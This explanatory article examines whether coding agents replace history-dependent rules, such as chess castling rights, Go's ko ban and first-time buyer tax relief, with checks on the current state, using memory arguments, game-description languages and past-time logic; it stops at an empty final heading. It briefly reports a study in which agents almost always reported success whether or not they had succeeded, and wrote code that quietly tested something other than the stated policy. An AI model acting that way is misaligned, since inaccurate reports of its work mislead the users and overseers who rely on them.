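# Do coding agents replace history-dependent rules with checks on the current state?

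## What does it mean to replace a history-dependent rule with a state-based shortcut?

To apply a speed limit, one needs to know only the car's current speed. Other rules depend on something that happened earlier, and a program that checks only the current state can get them wrong. AI systems now turn many written rules into software, which raises the question of whether they tend to check some feature of the present instead of the past event that the rule is about.

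The relief for first-time buyers from stamp duty land tax, which people pay when they buy property in England and Northern Ireland, is an everyday example of a history-dependent rule. HMRC's *SDLTM29811*, a page of the UK tax authority's internal manual, lists the conditions. Most concern the current purchase: it must be a single dwelling, it must cost no more than £500,000, and the buyer must intend to live there. But the buyer must also be a first-time buyer, which the *Finance Act 2003* defines as someone who "has not previously been a purchaser" of a major interest in a dwelling. According to HMRC's *SDLTM29845*, that covers dwellings anywhere in the world and of any value, and an inheritance, a gift or a part share is enough to disqualify the buyer, although a lease with less than 21 years to run is not.

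Suppose a programmer codes this condition as "owns no home now". The check works for anyone who has never owned a home and for anyone who owns one today. It fails for someone who sold a flat in 2015 and has rented since, and for someone who inherited a quarter of a grandmother's house and sold the share a month later. Both pass the check because they own no home now, but their past ownership disqualifies them. Someone who never acquired a home cannot own one today, so the check never rejects a real first-time buyer. Its only errors are granting relief to people who aren't entitled to it.

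Chess has a rule of the same kind for castling, a move in which the king moves two squares toward a rook and the rook lands on the square the king has just crossed. Under the Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), a player loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and loses it with a particular rook once that rook has moved. Castling is also temporarily prevented while a piece stands between the king and the rook, or while an enemy piece attacks a square where the king stands, crosses or lands. A player can check these temporary conditions by looking at the board, but the current position doesn't always show whether the king has moved and returned to its original square.

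A state-based shortcut for castling is to check that the king and rook stand on their home squares. The chess programming tutorial *eight devlog* starts with this check, because a piece away from its starting square must have moved. It then warns that "this is not enough", because a piece can return, and adds a stored record of which side may still castle in which direction. Released software has shown the same symptom. Keisial's bug report on a chess app, *Castling after having moved the king*, describes a black king that moved across the board, returned to its starting square and castled.

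### The terms

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code with little human help. In the usual design, described in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), the model has a code editor and a command line, reads the output and error messages of its own scripts, and tries again. The software around the model, called the harness, is part of the agent, so the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026) compares configurations of model and harness. It covers agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and eight other models.

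The *history* is the full sequence of moves or events so far. The *position* is what anyone can see now, which in a board game is the pieces on the board and whose turn it is. The *state* is everything a program stores about the present, and it may include recorded facts about the past. The code of a Python chess library, python-chess' *Source code for chess*, shows the difference in two text records of the starting setup. The shorter one lists only the pieces on their squares. The longer one adds "w KQkq - 0 1", where "w" means that White is to move, "KQkq" briefly summarizes the past by recording that all four castling rights are intact, "-" means that no pawn is open to the special capture called en passant, and the two numbers are move counters.

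A *memory variable* is a stored value that preserves a fact about the past. It can be as small as the two bits per side that the Chessprogramming wiki suggests for castling rights, but some rules require much more storage. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, has rules against shuttling a piece back and forth and against endless chases. The simulator in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) tracks the last four squares of each player's most recently moved piece for the shuttling rule, and it needs the board's history for the chasing rule.

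A rule is *history-dependent* if its verdict can differ between two histories that end in the same position. A rule can mention the past without being history-dependent. For example, FIDE lets a pawn advance two squares "on its first move". Pawns never move backwards, so a program can tell whether a pawn has moved by checking whether it is still on its starting rank. Castling is history-dependent because two games can reach the same position with different castling rights.

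A *proxy* is a feature of the position that usually, but not always, agrees with a history-dependent condition. A *substitution error* is code that tests a proxy where the written rule requires a fact about the history. Correct code also reads the state when it checks a castling flag, so "state-based shortcut" here means checking the position alone.

### Other ways to get such a rule wrong

In the clearest example in this literature, a coding agent replaced a check on a vendor's country with a check on its name. Ivanov and colleagues gave the agent work in the business software of a fictional company whose policy was to order only from American vendors. The vendor records included a country code, but the agent kept vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The researchers judged that the agent had understood the policy and then written code that tested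 something else. This policy didn't depend on history, but a substitution error has the same form when a rule depends on a past event and the agent's code tests something else.

Omitting a rule is a different failure from replacing it with a shortcut. In the same trials, a policy required that an employee's days off be consecutive, but the agent ignored this rule and its plan contained no substitute. *Boardwalk* (2025), a study in which language models wrote code for board games, reports that most implementations of checkers ignored the rule that a player who can capture must do so.

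In castling, it is hard to tell whether a program has replaced the rule about past moves or simply left it out. FIDE's description of the move already has the king start "from its original square" and move toward a rook on its own original square, and a separate clause bans castling with pieces that have moved. A program that checks only the home squares may be using them as a proxy for the ban, or it may implement the description faithfully and omit the ban. Either way, it would allow the same illegal moves. Names or comments in the code could distinguish the two cases, for instance if a function named "has never moved" only looks up the king's square. The tax relief is a clearer test because none of its conditions concerns whether the buyer owns a home today, so a check of current ownership is almost certainly a substitute for the condition about the past.

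An ambiguous rule can lead to a wrong program even when the coding agent hasn't replaced a history-dependent rule with a check on the current state. ChessBase's *Revisiting Tim Krabbé and Babson* quotes an older castling law that lacked today's phrase "along the player's first rank". Taken literally, the law let a king castle up its own file with a pawn newly promoted to a rook, since that rook had never moved. A program that allowed this would be following one reading of an ambiguous law. An error can be called a substitution only if the rule's text is clear about which past event counts.

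A program can also record the history but update the record wrongly. In *Possible bug in Chess960 software?*, a thread on the chess server Lichess, a player of Chess960 (a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank) complained that the site would not let them castle although neither the king nor the rook had moved. A reply attributed this to an earlier capture on the corner square a1: the software apparently treated the captured piece as a rook and cancelled the castling right. That program had a memory variable and wrongly forbade a legal move, whereas a home-square check errs by allowing an illegal one. However, "a capture on a1" is itself a proxy for "the capture of a rook", so the same kind of replacement can occur in the code that updates the record.

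A model can also check the right condition at the wrong time. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on software for embedded devices, including state machines, which are programs that move between named states as events arrive. In 32% of the 50 faulty state-machine outputs examined, the model had evaluated a condition at the wrong point. In one example, a device whose connection timer runs out should do a factory reset if this was its first connection and log a warning otherwise. The model included the first-connection test but placed it after the device had already entered the disconnected state. The requirement was explicit and the test was present, so the model had neither misread nor omitted the rule. It also hadn't replaced the test of the device's history with a check on its current state.

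The wandering king's illegal move in Keisial's report could come from a home-square check, a missing clause, or a "has moved" flag that the program failed to set. One illegal move isn't enough to tell which, so someone has to read the code or run it on more games that would distinguish these causes.

### What "systematically" would require

A few wrong castling routines would not show that the error is systematic, because castling has several conditions and programmers of every kind get such rules wrong for many reasons. The fair comparison is with equally hard rules that depend only on the current position. One candidate is the ban on castling through an attacked square, which requires the program to work out every enemy attack on the king's path. If agents fail just as often on rules like that one, history dependence is not the cause of their errors.

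The errors would also have to consistently match the result of the state-based check. Code that replaces "has never moved" with "stands on its home square" wrongly lets a king castle after it has moved and returned, but never stops an unmoved king from castling. A mix of wrong permissions and wrong refusals would suggest ordinary bugs instead. A shortcut can also make a rule too strict. If a pension is open to anyone who ever worked for a firm, code that checks whether a person "works there now" would wrongly turn away former employees.

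Finally, the pattern would have to hold across models and rules, since a single model may have a quirk and a single rule may be a special case. Castling is a likely special case because it is famous and public code for it is plentiful, so an agent could reproduce a correct or faulty routine without working anything out from the text. Since a coding agent is a model plus a harness, the harness should vary as well.

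The error can be systematic even if it is rare. This would be the case if agents got 3% of history-dependent rules wrong but only 1% of equally hard rules about the present, and the extra failures consistently matched what the state-based shortcut would produce across models.

### Why the error can go unnoticed

Code with a substitution error runs and usually gives the right answer, so the agent gets little feedback that anything is wrong. Ivanov and colleagues describe how a misspelled field name or malformed request raises an error message, which the agent reads and fixes, while a breach of policy usually raises none. Their agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. The study used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken, but more recent work also finds that crashes are a small part of the problem. In *The Last Mile of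 Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), where nine agents converted clinical trial protocols into structured data, execution failures made up at most 3.6% of the failing runs in any task. The rest produced usable output with wrong content. A wrong castling check can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Claude Code*, a note by mlehaptics from a chess-software project that uses Anthropic's coding agent, a comparison over 100 positions found correct moves for 1,124 of 1,129 pieces. The other five had castling moves that do not exist, and the fault arose only when the king had moved away and a rook had since arrived on the king's home square. It is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote that routine, so the case shows how easily such a bug can be missed but is not evidence about who makes it. Developers often decide whether to accept generated game code by testing it on sampled play,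 which may contain no such position.

### What evidence there is

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test whether coding agents systematically replace history-dependent rules with checks on the current state. Existing error counts can't answer this because their categories are too broad. *FLARE* (2026), which classifies coding agents' mistakes, has a single class for code that runs or looks plausible but violates the required behaviour, covering errors in algorithms, boundaries, business logic and reasoning about state. Huang and colleagues use four categories for state machines, but none is for state-based proxies.

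The nearest evidence comes from studies in which a language model writes a game's rules as a program, called a code world model, so that a planning algorithm can search through possible moves. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) specifies a function that lists the valid actions "from a given state". In the version used in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), the state must contain at least the board and the current player. A model that needs a memory variable has to add it unprompted, so it could easily replace a history-dependent rule with a check on the current position. Yet Aguilar Martín found that the models correctly encoded the rules they received, and that the damage came from a rule missing from their instructions. This is mild evidence that models are not generally careless with written rules. The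 experiments did not compare rules about the past with rules about the present, so whether models replace the former with the latter remains an open question.

There is also evidence that models can write programs that use memory when a task calls for it. In *Trace2ST* (2026), a language model reconstructed industrial control programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Its programs used timers, which keep track of elapsed time, and agreed with 94% of the behaviour in recordings the model had not seen, against 40% for a method that learns a state machine directly from the data. However, the model worked from recordings rather than written rules. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026) starts from text, and one of its methods includes a separate step that prompts the model to look for places where tracking history may help.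 The inclusion of this step suggests that models may neglect history without a reminder, but it does not measure how often they do.

The remaining evidence is less direct. Formal rule languages show what is needed to express a rule about past events. Research on shortcut learning, in which trained models rely on features that merely tend to accompany the right answer, suggests why a model might use a proxy instead of the history. Work on software testing bears on whether anyone would notice the substitution.

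## When can a rule be decided from the current position alone?

For some rules, it is correct to check only the current position. To call such a check a mistake, one has to show that the position lacks information the rule needs, which can be tested exactly.

### The definition and a worked example

Write *h* for a history, *o(h)* for the position in which it ends, and *R(h)* for the rule's verdict after that history, such as "White may castle" or "White may not". The position determines the verdict exactly when, for all legal histories *h* and *h′*,

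*o(h) = o(h′)* implies *R(h) = R(h′)*.

If the condition holds, a program could in principle decide every case correctly by looking up the verdict in a table with one entry per position. If it fails, the rule is history-dependent. Two histories that end in the same position with different verdicts are called an *aliased pair*. A program that receives only the position gives the same answer for both, so for a yes-or-no rule it gets exactly one of them wrong. A single aliased pair therefore proves that no function of the position implements the rule, and aliased pairs make good test items for the same reason.

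A short chess game provides an aliased pair for castling. After 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.g3 g6 3.Bg2 Bg7, White may castle on the next move because the white king and the rook on h1 have never moved, the squares f1 and g1 between them are empty, and no black piece attacks e1, f1 or g1. If both players instead move a rook out and back with 4.Rg1 Rg8 5.Rh1 Rh8, every piece stands where it stood after the third move, and it is White's turn again. But White may no longer castle with the rook on h1, because it has moved.

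People make this mistake too. According to EncycloReader, the leading players Gata Kamsky, Viktor Korchnoi and Richard Réti all castled illegally in serious games because they forgot that the king or rook had moved and returned, and opponents have not always noticed.

Go also has aliased pairs. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. A *ko* is a shape in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. Article 6 of *The Japanese Rules of Go* (Nihon Ki-in, 1989) prevents this by banning a player who has just lost a stone in a ko from recapturing there on the next move. Suppose Black can capture in a ko, and two points elsewhere, X and Y, are empty and a stone at either would capture nothing. In one game, Black captures in the ko, White plays at X and Black plays at Y. In another, Black plays at Y, White plays at X and Black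 then captures in the ko. Both games produce the same board with White to play, but White may recapture only in the first.

### Adding memory

A program can solve the problem with memory variables, together called *m*, that it updates after every move. It computes the new *m* from the old *m*, the old position, the move and the new position. It then decides the rule from the current position and *m*. This works for every rule that depends only on the moves so far, because *m* can always be the full list of moves.

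*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) applies the same construction to learning agents whose reward may depend on everything they have done. It adds a *monitor*, a machine that updates its state as it reads events, and combines the monitor's state with the environment's. The reward then depends only on the current combined state, and the paper proves that an agent can act optimally using that state alone.

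### How much memory is enough

A program needs far less than the full list of moves to apply the castling rule. The minimum depends on which histories it can safely treat as the same, and these must give the same verdicts after any further moves as well as now. After 1.Nf3 Nf6, White cannot castle because the bishop on f1 is in the way. If the players add 2.Rg1 Rg8 3.Rh1 Rh8, the board is unchanged and White still cannot castle. But once the bishop leaves f1, White may castle in the first game and not in the second, because the rook has moved. The program therefore has to record the rook's move while castling is still blocked in both games.

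Two histories are *Myhill–Nerode equivalent* if following both with the same moves always leads to the same verdict. The term comes from the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who studied machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. As *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains, a machine with finitely many states can decide which strings to accept exactly when the strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class. For a game, the string is the list of moves, and the machine's state covers both the position and the memory.

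Since the program can read the current position, its memory only has to separate classes that share a position. Let *k* be the largest number of classes at any one position. The memory needs at least *k* different values. With fewer, two classes at that position would share a value, the program would treat them alike from then on, and some continuation would lead to a wrong verdict. It needs no more than *k*, because the program can reuse the same values at every position.

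For castling, *k* is 16. Each side may still be able to castle on both wings, only on the king's side, only on the queen's side, or on neither, so there are four possibilities for White times four for Black. A program therefore needs at least four bits to record them. A program with three "has moved" flags per side, one for the king and one for each rook, is also correct, but it stores more than necessary because the rook flags stop mattering once the king has moved.

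Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, prove a result of this form for a family of decision problems in which two histories can end at the same observation but lead to different rewards. Their method first separates hidden conditions that give different immediate rewards. It then keeps separating any two conditions from which the same visible step leads to conditions already separated, until nothing more splits. In one test environment, it reduced 216 states to 25. Their result doesn't cover castling because they assume, as the counting argument above does not, that no step merges two hidden conditions. A rook move merges two, because the right to castle with that rook is gone afterwards whether or not it existed before.

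A difference between two histories can take a long time to matter. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so two different boards can allow the same moves for many turns. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that is legal on one but not the other has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. With 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random suggests a legal move in more than 99% of states. A program that confuses histories can likewise follow the rules for a long time before it makes a visible mistake.

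### The memory that six rules require

The table shows how much memory four chess rules and two Go rules need. The chess entries follow the Laws in force since January 2023. FIDE (2026) lists a draft of new Laws for further discussion by a working group, so the wording may change. *Superko* is a stricter ban on repetition in Go. The version in the American Go Association's *Official AGA Rules of Go* (1991) forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position with the same player to play.

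| Rule | Fact missing from the position | Sufficient memory | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castling (FIDE, 3.8.2.1) | Whether the king or rook has moved | One bit per side and wing | 16 values |
| En passant (FIDE, 3.7.3) | Whether the enemy pawn has just advanced two squares | That pawn's file, or "none" | 9 values, of which 6 are needed |
| Fifty-move rule (FIDE, 9.3) | Time since the last pawn move or capture | A counter of single moves | Up to 101 values |
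| Threefold repetition (FIDE, 9.2) | How often the position has occurred | Positions since the last pawn move or capture | Up to about 150 positions |
| Simple ko (Nihon Ki-in, Article 6) | Whether the opponent has just captured in this ko | The forbidden point, or "none" | Up to 362 values |
| Superko (American Go Association, Rule 6) | Whether the board has occurred before | All earlier boards, with the player to move | Grows throughout the game |

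En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it, as if that pawn had advanced only one. The obvious way to record such an advance uses nine values, one for each file and one for "none". Six values are enough, including "none", because the advance matters only if the pawn lands next to an enemy pawn. On a rank of eight squares, at most five pawns of one colour can each have an enemy pawn beside them, for example on a, c, d, f and g with enemy pawns on b, e and h.

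The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a pawn move or capture, so the counter must reach 100 single moves. At 75 moves by each side the draw becomes automatic.

To detect threefold repetition, a chess program needs a list of past positions instead of a counter. It can clear the list after every pawn move or capture, because pawns never move backwards and captured pieces never return. The automatic draw after 75 moves by each player without a pawn move or capture then limits the list to about 150 positions.

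A program that checks for repetition also has to remember castling rights, because FIDE counts two positions as the same only if the possible moves are the same too. Suppose the players in the earlier example continue with 6.Rg1 Rg8 7.Rh1 Rh8. The same pieces are now on the same squares for the third time with White to move. But White could castle on the first occasion and cannot now, so the first occasion doesn't count. The first true threefold repetition comes after 8.Rg1 Rg8, when both rooks are on the g-file for the third time with White to move. A program that compares only the boards would allow the draw one move too early.

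A chess program can discard old positions after a pawn move, but Go has no equivalent move, because captures empty points that players can fill again. The exact wording of the superko rule also affects what a program must store. In *Our Interpretation of AGA Rules*, the British Go Association takes the rule to forbid players from recreating a board position that they created with an earlier play. Suppose White's play creates a board position and Black then passes, leaving White to play. If Black later recreates that position, the move breaks the American rule as written, because the position has already occurred with White to play. It doesn't break the British version, because White created the position the first time. A program must therefore record who created each position under the British version, and who was to move under the American one.

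The Japanese rules of Go avoid this burden on memory. Under Article 12, the game ends without a result if a whole-board position recurs and both players agree. According to the Nihon Ki-in's commentary, the rule relies on the players' agreement because the cycle is difficult to check.

### Does every rule depend only on the state if the state is rich enough?

One could object that the two kinds of rule don't really differ. Castling depends only on the current state if that state includes castling rights, and so does every other rule in the table if the state includes every past move.

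This objection is mathematically correct, and it shows that whether a rule is history-dependent always depends on how the present is represented. Castling is history-dependent if the representation includes only the pieces and the player to move, but not if it also includes the castling rights, as the longer text record in python-chess does. In *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) develops a related idea for observers with limited memory, treating two histories as the same for an observer if no strategy available to it could tell them apart. Access to a clock also changes what an observer can do. In Nixon's example, a controller that can read the step number needs only one internal state to listen at the first step and open a door at the second, but it would need two without a clock.

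However, a program that has already been written uses a particular representation, so one can apply the earlier test to the information its check actually reads instead of to the position. If two histories give the check identical information but the rule requires different verdicts, the check is wrong for one of them because the representation leaves out information the rule needs. A better condition on the same information can't fix this. The check has to read something more, and if the program doesn't yet store that information, the programmer has to add it and keep it up to date.

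A rule specification can define a state that lacks information one of its own rules needs. The formal Go rules of the program KataGo (2021) include final "cleanup" phases, which settle the score under Japanese-style rules. The state in these phases consists of the stones on the board, marks on points where a ko recapture is forbidden, and the player to move. The marks store the history needed for the recapture ban, so a program can enforce the ban from the current state alone. But a phase also ends if a player passes from a state in which that player has already passed during the phase. The state does not record earlier passes, so a program needs extra memory to apply this rule.

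By the same argument, a coding agent is to blame for getting a history-dependent rule wrong only if it could have stored or read the missing fact. Suppose a developer asks for a function that receives only the pieces and the player to move and cannot store anything between calls. No such function can get castling right in both games of the aliased pair, so its failure is evidence of a badly specified task, not of a tendency to take shortcuts.

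### Programs with incomplete memory

A program can store something about the past and still confuse histories that the rule treats differently. Consider a program that sets a flag whenever a white rook leaves h1 and lets White castle on that side if the flag is clear, the king has never moved, a white rook stands on h1 and the temporary conditions are met. It handles the earlier aliased pair correctly. But it fails in this game:

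1.a4 b6 2.Ra3 Bb7 3.g4 Bxh1 4.Rg3 Bb7 5.Nh3 d6 6.Rg1 Nd7 7.Bg2 e6 8.Rh1 h6

Black's bishop captures the original rook on h1 before that rook has ever moved, so the flag stays clear. White's other rook then travels from a1 to h1 via a3, g3 and g1. The king has not moved, f1 and g1 are empty, and Black attacks none of the king's squares, so the program lets White castle. The move is illegal because the rook now on h1 has moved four times. The program checks that no white rook has left h1, which usually gives the same result as checking that this rook has never moved.

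The fix is to cancel the castling right whenever any piece leaves h1 or lands on it. In ordinary chess this is exact, because until the original rook moves, another piece can land on h1 only by capturing it. In Chess960, where the rook may start on another square, the same update can cancel a right that still exists, as apparently happened in the Lichess case. So the other rules of the game determine whether a stored fact is an exact record or only a proxy.

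Memory can also start with the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues' proof about the least memory needed assumes that the program starts with the correct class. A chess program that loads a diagram of a game in progress doesn't have that information, because the diagram shows only the pieces. If the program grants castling rights whenever the king and rook are on their home squares, its verdict depends on that proxy even if it makes every later update correctly.

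Other incomplete records make a rule too strict. A Go program might implement simple ko by remembering the point of any single captured stone and forbidding a play there on the next move. This would also forbid a legal play called a *snapback*, in which a player lets the opponent capture one stone and then plays on the same point to capture a larger group. The ko rule is meant to stop players from taking a single stone back and forth, so the program also has to check that the recapture would take only the stone that has just made the capture.

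## How do game and rule languages record the past?

A program that applies the castling rule has to store a fact about earlier moves, so its author must decide what to store, when to change it and how long to keep it. Some formal languages for game rules leave much more of this work to the author than others. The choice of language therefore affects which mistakes a human or model can make when turning a written rule into code.

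### The Game Description Language

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without human help. The standard format for these rules is the Game Description Language (GDL), which describes a game through logical facts and rules. Romero, Saffidine and Thielscher (2014), in *Solving the Inferential Frame Problem in the General Game Description Language*, list its reserved words. Six of them matter here:

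- `init(F)`: fact F holds at the start of the game.
- `true(F)`: F holds in the current state.
- `legal(P,M)`: player P may make move M.
- `does(P,M)`: P makes move M.
- `next(F)`: F will hold in the next state.
- `terminal`: the game is over.

The writer of a game description chooses every name except the language's keywords. Thielscher's (2009) tutorial in *New Trends in General Game Playing* describes a chessboard with facts such as `cell(e,1,whiteKing)` and the player to move with `control(white)`. These facts cover only the current position, so the tutorial adds `canCastle` for each player and wing, and `enPassant` for a file.

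GDL makes such additions necessary because `legal` and `terminal` may not depend on `does` (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025, *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)*). A rule about legal moves can therefore depend only on the current state, so the game's author has to use `next` to carry forward any past event that the rule needs.

Suppose an author wants to record that the white king has moved. In the notation below, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. Castling is written as a king's move from e1 to g1, and `otherConditions` stands for everything else the move requires, including that the king and rook are on their home squares.

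```
next(kingMoved) :- does(white, move(U,V,X,Y)), true(cell(U,V,whiteKing)).
next(kingMoved) :- true(kingMoved).
legal(white, move(e,1,g,1)) :- otherConditions, not true(kingMoved).
```

The first line makes the fact true when the king moves, the second keeps it true after later moves, and the third uses it. GDL needs the second line because the simulator discards the old state after every move, and any fact that no `next` rule derives again becomes false (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*).

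Without the second line, `kingMoved` is true while Black chooses a reply and becomes false once Black has moved. It is therefore always false on White's turn, so White can castle even after the king has moved and returned to its home square. The description still has a `kingMoved` fact, a rule that sets it and a rule that tests it, but it allows the same moves as a description that checks only whether the king is on its home square.

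The effect of forgetting the renewal rule depends on which fact the author stores. Thielscher's `canCastle` is true at the start and becomes false when a player loses the right to castle. If nothing renews it, every castling right disappears after the first move, and the first player who tries to castle will notice. With `kingMoved`, the same omission allows illegal castling, and the error shows only after a king has moved and returned to its starting square.

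A GDL game description needs renewal rules even for the board. The tic-tac-toe description in Romero and colleagues includes a rule that every cell except the one just marked keeps its contents. Their method automatically rewrites such rules as rules about which facts become false, and this speeds up play in most of the competition games they tested. They prove that the rewritten description behaves like the original, so any error caused by a missing renewal rule remains.

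A language can also keep facts by default. In the game solver described in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024), a fact persists after a move unless a rule makes an exception. Someone writing chess rules this way could leave out the second line above, but would have to cancel the right to capture en passant, which lasts for only one move. If they forgot, a player could make the capture many moves too late. GDL's default instead makes it easy to lose a lasting fact such as `kingMoved`.

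### Languages with variables and ready-made terms

*Regular Boardgames* (Kowalski, Mika and colleagues, 2019) presents a language meant to be faster to process than GDL and easier to write. It reports that people writing in GDL often encode only simplified rules when the real ones are difficult or slow to express, as with captures in Go. An existing GDL file is therefore not always a reliable standard for judging another program.

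Regular Boardgames has whole-number variables, which its designers added partly because chess needs flags for castling and en passant. A variable starts at zero and keeps its value until a rule changes it, so a variable such as `kingMoved` doesn't have to be set again each turn. The game's author has to set it to 1 in every rule that moves the king and check that it is 0 before allowing castling. If the author forgets to set it in one rule, such as the one for captures by the king, the game won't record those moves.

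The language also stores the place that play has reached in the rules. If players first place pieces and then move them, the author can write the two stages in order, and the stored place shows which one applies. Kowalski and colleagues prove that the language can describe every finite game without chance, hidden information or simultaneous moves. An author could write out the entire tree of possible games, and the place in the rules would then identify every move so far. Such rules would be impractically long for chess, but they show that the language can record whatever history any of these games needs.

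Some older game languages cannot record the past. Kowalski and colleagues note that METAGAME, a 1992 system for chess-like games, could not express castling or en passant. Anyone translating chess into it would have to omit or approximate these rules, so we would learn little about the translator from the result.

Ludii, a system that builds games from ready-made concepts, has terms that refer directly to the past. *Please explain how noRepeat works*, by Ludii developer Piette (2020), describes the rule `(no Repeat)` as a filter that removes every move leading to a state that has already occurred. A game designer can therefore ban repetition without writing code to store earlier boards. Ludii also has counters for moves and turns. The dataset *ludii instruction answer*, which pairs requests with Ludii code, contains a game that changes from a "Placement" phase to a "Movement" phase once a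 player has no pieces left in hand. In another of its games, players may not place a piece on any site in a list of remembered values.

An author who uses a ready-made term still has to know exactly what it means. Piette's reply mentions plans for a more flexible test that would distinguish "situational" from "positional" repetition. In Go, situational repetition takes into account whose turn it is when comparing boards, while positional repetition ignores it. About six weeks later, walton (2020), who was using a repetition test, reported in *(is Repeat InGame) false positives?* that a game had ended after a single pass although the position had not been repeated. The user suspected either a bug in Ludii or a misunderstanding of the term.

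OpenSpiel, a library for research on game-playing programs, specifies an interface instead of a rule language. *CoToan* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the interface's main operations: finding the legal actions, applying an action, checking whether the game is over and returning the results. The programmer writes ordinary code for each of them. OpenSpiel keeps a list of the actions played, but the programmer must write any rule about repetition, phases or move limits. A coding agent asked to write a game in Python must also write these rules itself and is equally free to choose how.

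Game Courier, a system for playing chess variants online, also relies on the game's author to maintain flags. The Chess Variant Pages' *How to Enforce Rules in Game Courier* recommends flagging the starting squares of the kings and rooks to show that they have not moved. The guide covers rooks captured before they move, the case that the incomplete program in the previous section missed.

| Format | Does a stored fact last by default? | Ready-made records or terms for the past |
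|---|---|---|
| GDL | No | None |
| Regular Boardgames | Yes | Place reached in the rules |
| Ludii | Yes | Repetition, passes, phases, remembered values, move counts |
| OpenSpiel | Yes, in ordinary program variables | List of actions played |

### What a chess position record leaves out

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) is the standard way to write a chess position on one line. The longer python-chess text record explained earlier uses this format. FEN has six fields. The fifth counts the moves by both players since the last pawn move or capture, and the sixth gives the move number.

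A program that loads a FEN record can therefore apply the rules on castling, en passant and the fifty-move draw. It can't apply threefold repetition, because FEN omits earlier positions. These two games show the gap:

- 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8 3.Nf3 Nf6 4.Ng1 Ng8
- 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 Nc6 3.Ng1 Ng8 4.Nb1 Nb8

Both games end in the starting position with White to move, and all six FEN fields match. The position has now occurred three times in the first game, so a player can claim a draw, but only twice in the second. A program that receives only the FEN record can't distinguish the two games, which makes them an aliased pair.

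A function that receives a FEN record only has to read the castling rights, because whoever produced the record has already applied the rule about past moves. A coding task that uses FEN therefore tests the agent on that rule only if its code must update the record after each move.

### Writing conditions about the past directly

*Past-time temporal logic* lets an author write a condition about the past without designing any memory. It adds four operators to ordinary logic. If A and B are statements that can be true or false at each step, then:

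- **previous A** means that A was true one step ago.
- **once A** means that A is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- **historically A** means that A is true now and was true at every earlier step.
- **A since B** means that B was true at some step up to now, and A has been true at every step after it.

Under FIDE's Laws of Chess, a player has lost the right to castle "if the king has already moved". If A is "the king moves", castling therefore requires "not once A", meaning the king has never moved, and a similar condition for the rook. The en passant rule uses "previous" instead of "once", because only the opponent's latest move counts.

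In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu showed how to turn such formulas automatically into monitors of the kind introduced earlier. A monitor doesn't need to keep the whole history, because it can calculate each operator's new value from its last one:

once(A) at step *n* = A at step *n*, or once(A) at step *n* − 1

(A since B) at step *n* = B at step *n*, or [A at step *n*, and (A since B) at step *n* − 1]

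"Once A" and "A since B" are both false before the first step. "A since B" becomes true when B happens and stays true as long as A does. The monitor stores one bit for each "once", "since", "historically" and "previous" in the formula. If one operator contains another, the monitor calculates the inner one first. The monitor's memory grows with the length of the formula but not with the length of the game.

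The two `next` rules for `kingMoved` express the formula for "once" in GDL. The first covers a king move at this step, and the second carries the old value forward. Without the second, `kingMoved` would mean "the king has just moved" instead of "the king has ever moved".

A programmer who tests eligibility for first-time buyers' tax relief by checking current home ownership has used the operator "since" where the law requires "once". Buyers qualify only if "once acquired" is false. Someone who has acquired at most one home owns it now if "not sold since acquired" is true. Each condition needs a single bit, and acquiring a home sets both bits to true. Selling it resets only the second bit.

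The logic suits some history-dependent rules better than others. A formula that tests for 100 single moves without a pawn move or capture would need 99 nested uses of "previous", and so 99 bits, whereas a counter from 0 to 100 needs only seven bits. Repetition is even harder to express because the operators apply to fixed statements, so the formula would need a separate part for every possible board. A practical program stores the earlier boards instead.

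### Rewards that depend on the past

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, have used the same idea. Standard methods assume that a reward depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call a reward *non-Markovian* if it depends on earlier events. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove wrote such rewards as past-time formulas, then added variables to the state to track whether the formulas were true.

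*Reward machines*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), store this memory as the state of a small machine. Events move the machine between states, and each transition can give a reward. Suppose a robot should fetch coffee and then go to an office. The machine changes state when the robot gets the coffee, and it rewards reaching the office only from that second state. As with the monitors described earlier, the learning program receives both the machine's state and the robot's surroundings as input.

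The designer still has to include the second state. A machine with only one state can't distinguish a robot that has fetched coffee from one that hasn't, so it would have to reward both or neither for reaching the office. A castling check that reads only the board has the same problem.

### What automatic checks can verify

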